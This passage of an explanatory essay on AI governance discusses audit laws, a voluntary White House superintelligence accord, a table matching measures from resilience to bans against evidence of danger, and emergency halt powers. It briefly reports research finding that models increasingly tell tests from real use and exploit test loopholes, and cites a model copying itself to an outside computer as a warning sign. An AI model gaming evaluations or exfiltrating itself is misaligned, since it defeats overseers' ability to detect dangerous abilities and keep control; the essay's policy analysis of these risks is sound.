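Illinois followed with an audit law in 2026. Audits go further than disclosure because someone has to check what a company says. How useful they are depends on who pays the auditors and what the auditors are allowed to see. Arthur Andersen approved the books of the energy company Enron, which paid the accounting firm $52 million in 2000, the year before Enron collapsed. In AI, access has been the more pressing problem, since METR could publish only part of what it learned about OpenAI's agents.

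The federal government chose a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord on superintelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. A public promise still has some value, because journalists and employees can point out when a company breaks it. But the public would need the promise most when a company is under pressure from a rival, and the company could withdraw it then.

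### How much certainty does each option need?

Sunstein suggests matching the response to the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify only further research, somewhat stronger evidence might justify informing the public, and even stronger evidence might justify controls. The table takes a similar approach to AI.

| Measure | What would justify it | Harm it does if the danger isn't real |
| --- | --- | --- |
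| Resilience | Attacks or accidents from any source | Some wasted money |
| Registration, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers | An open question about the danger | Paperwork and some lost secrets |
| Outside audits | A fair chance that companies miss or hide serious faults | Higher costs and short delays |
| Conditional commitments | Good reason to think a particular warning sign would mean real danger | Little, unless the sign appears |
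| A legal power to order a temporary halt | A fair chance that an emergency will leave no time to pass a law | Possible misuse by officials |
| A long ban | A high enough risk, and good reason to think the ban would work | The loss of most benefits of advanced AI |

People who disagree about the danger can still sign the same conditional commitment, such as an agreement to stop training if a model copies itself to an outside computer. But such a commitment only works if somebody notices the warning sign. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed.

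Creating a power to halt development, which Dario Amodei requested in November 2026, requires less evidence than using it. Many countries let ministers close airports in an emergency, although nobody can say when the next one will come. Officials could use the power to punish a company they dislike. A law can reduce that risk by making any order expire quickly and letting a court review it, but lawmakers would have to choose in advance what standard of evidence the court should apply.

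A long ban needs the most evidence, and not only evidence of danger. As with the flood wall, the case for it also depends on how much of the risk it would remove, and a ban that other countries evaded might remove very little. Two governments that fear superintelligence equally could therefore disagree about a ban because only one trusts its rivals to comply.

Matching the response to the evidence works well when evidence builds up gradually, as it did for the ozone layer, but badly when the clearest evidence arrives together with the disaster. If AI speeds up its own development, a government could go from needing incident reports to needing a ban within months, and it can't negotiate a treaty or train inspectors that fast. But it can prepare without first deciding that the danger is real. Knowing who owns the largest collections of AI chips, and how to check what those chips are running,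 would be useful for ordinary regulation and essential for a ban.
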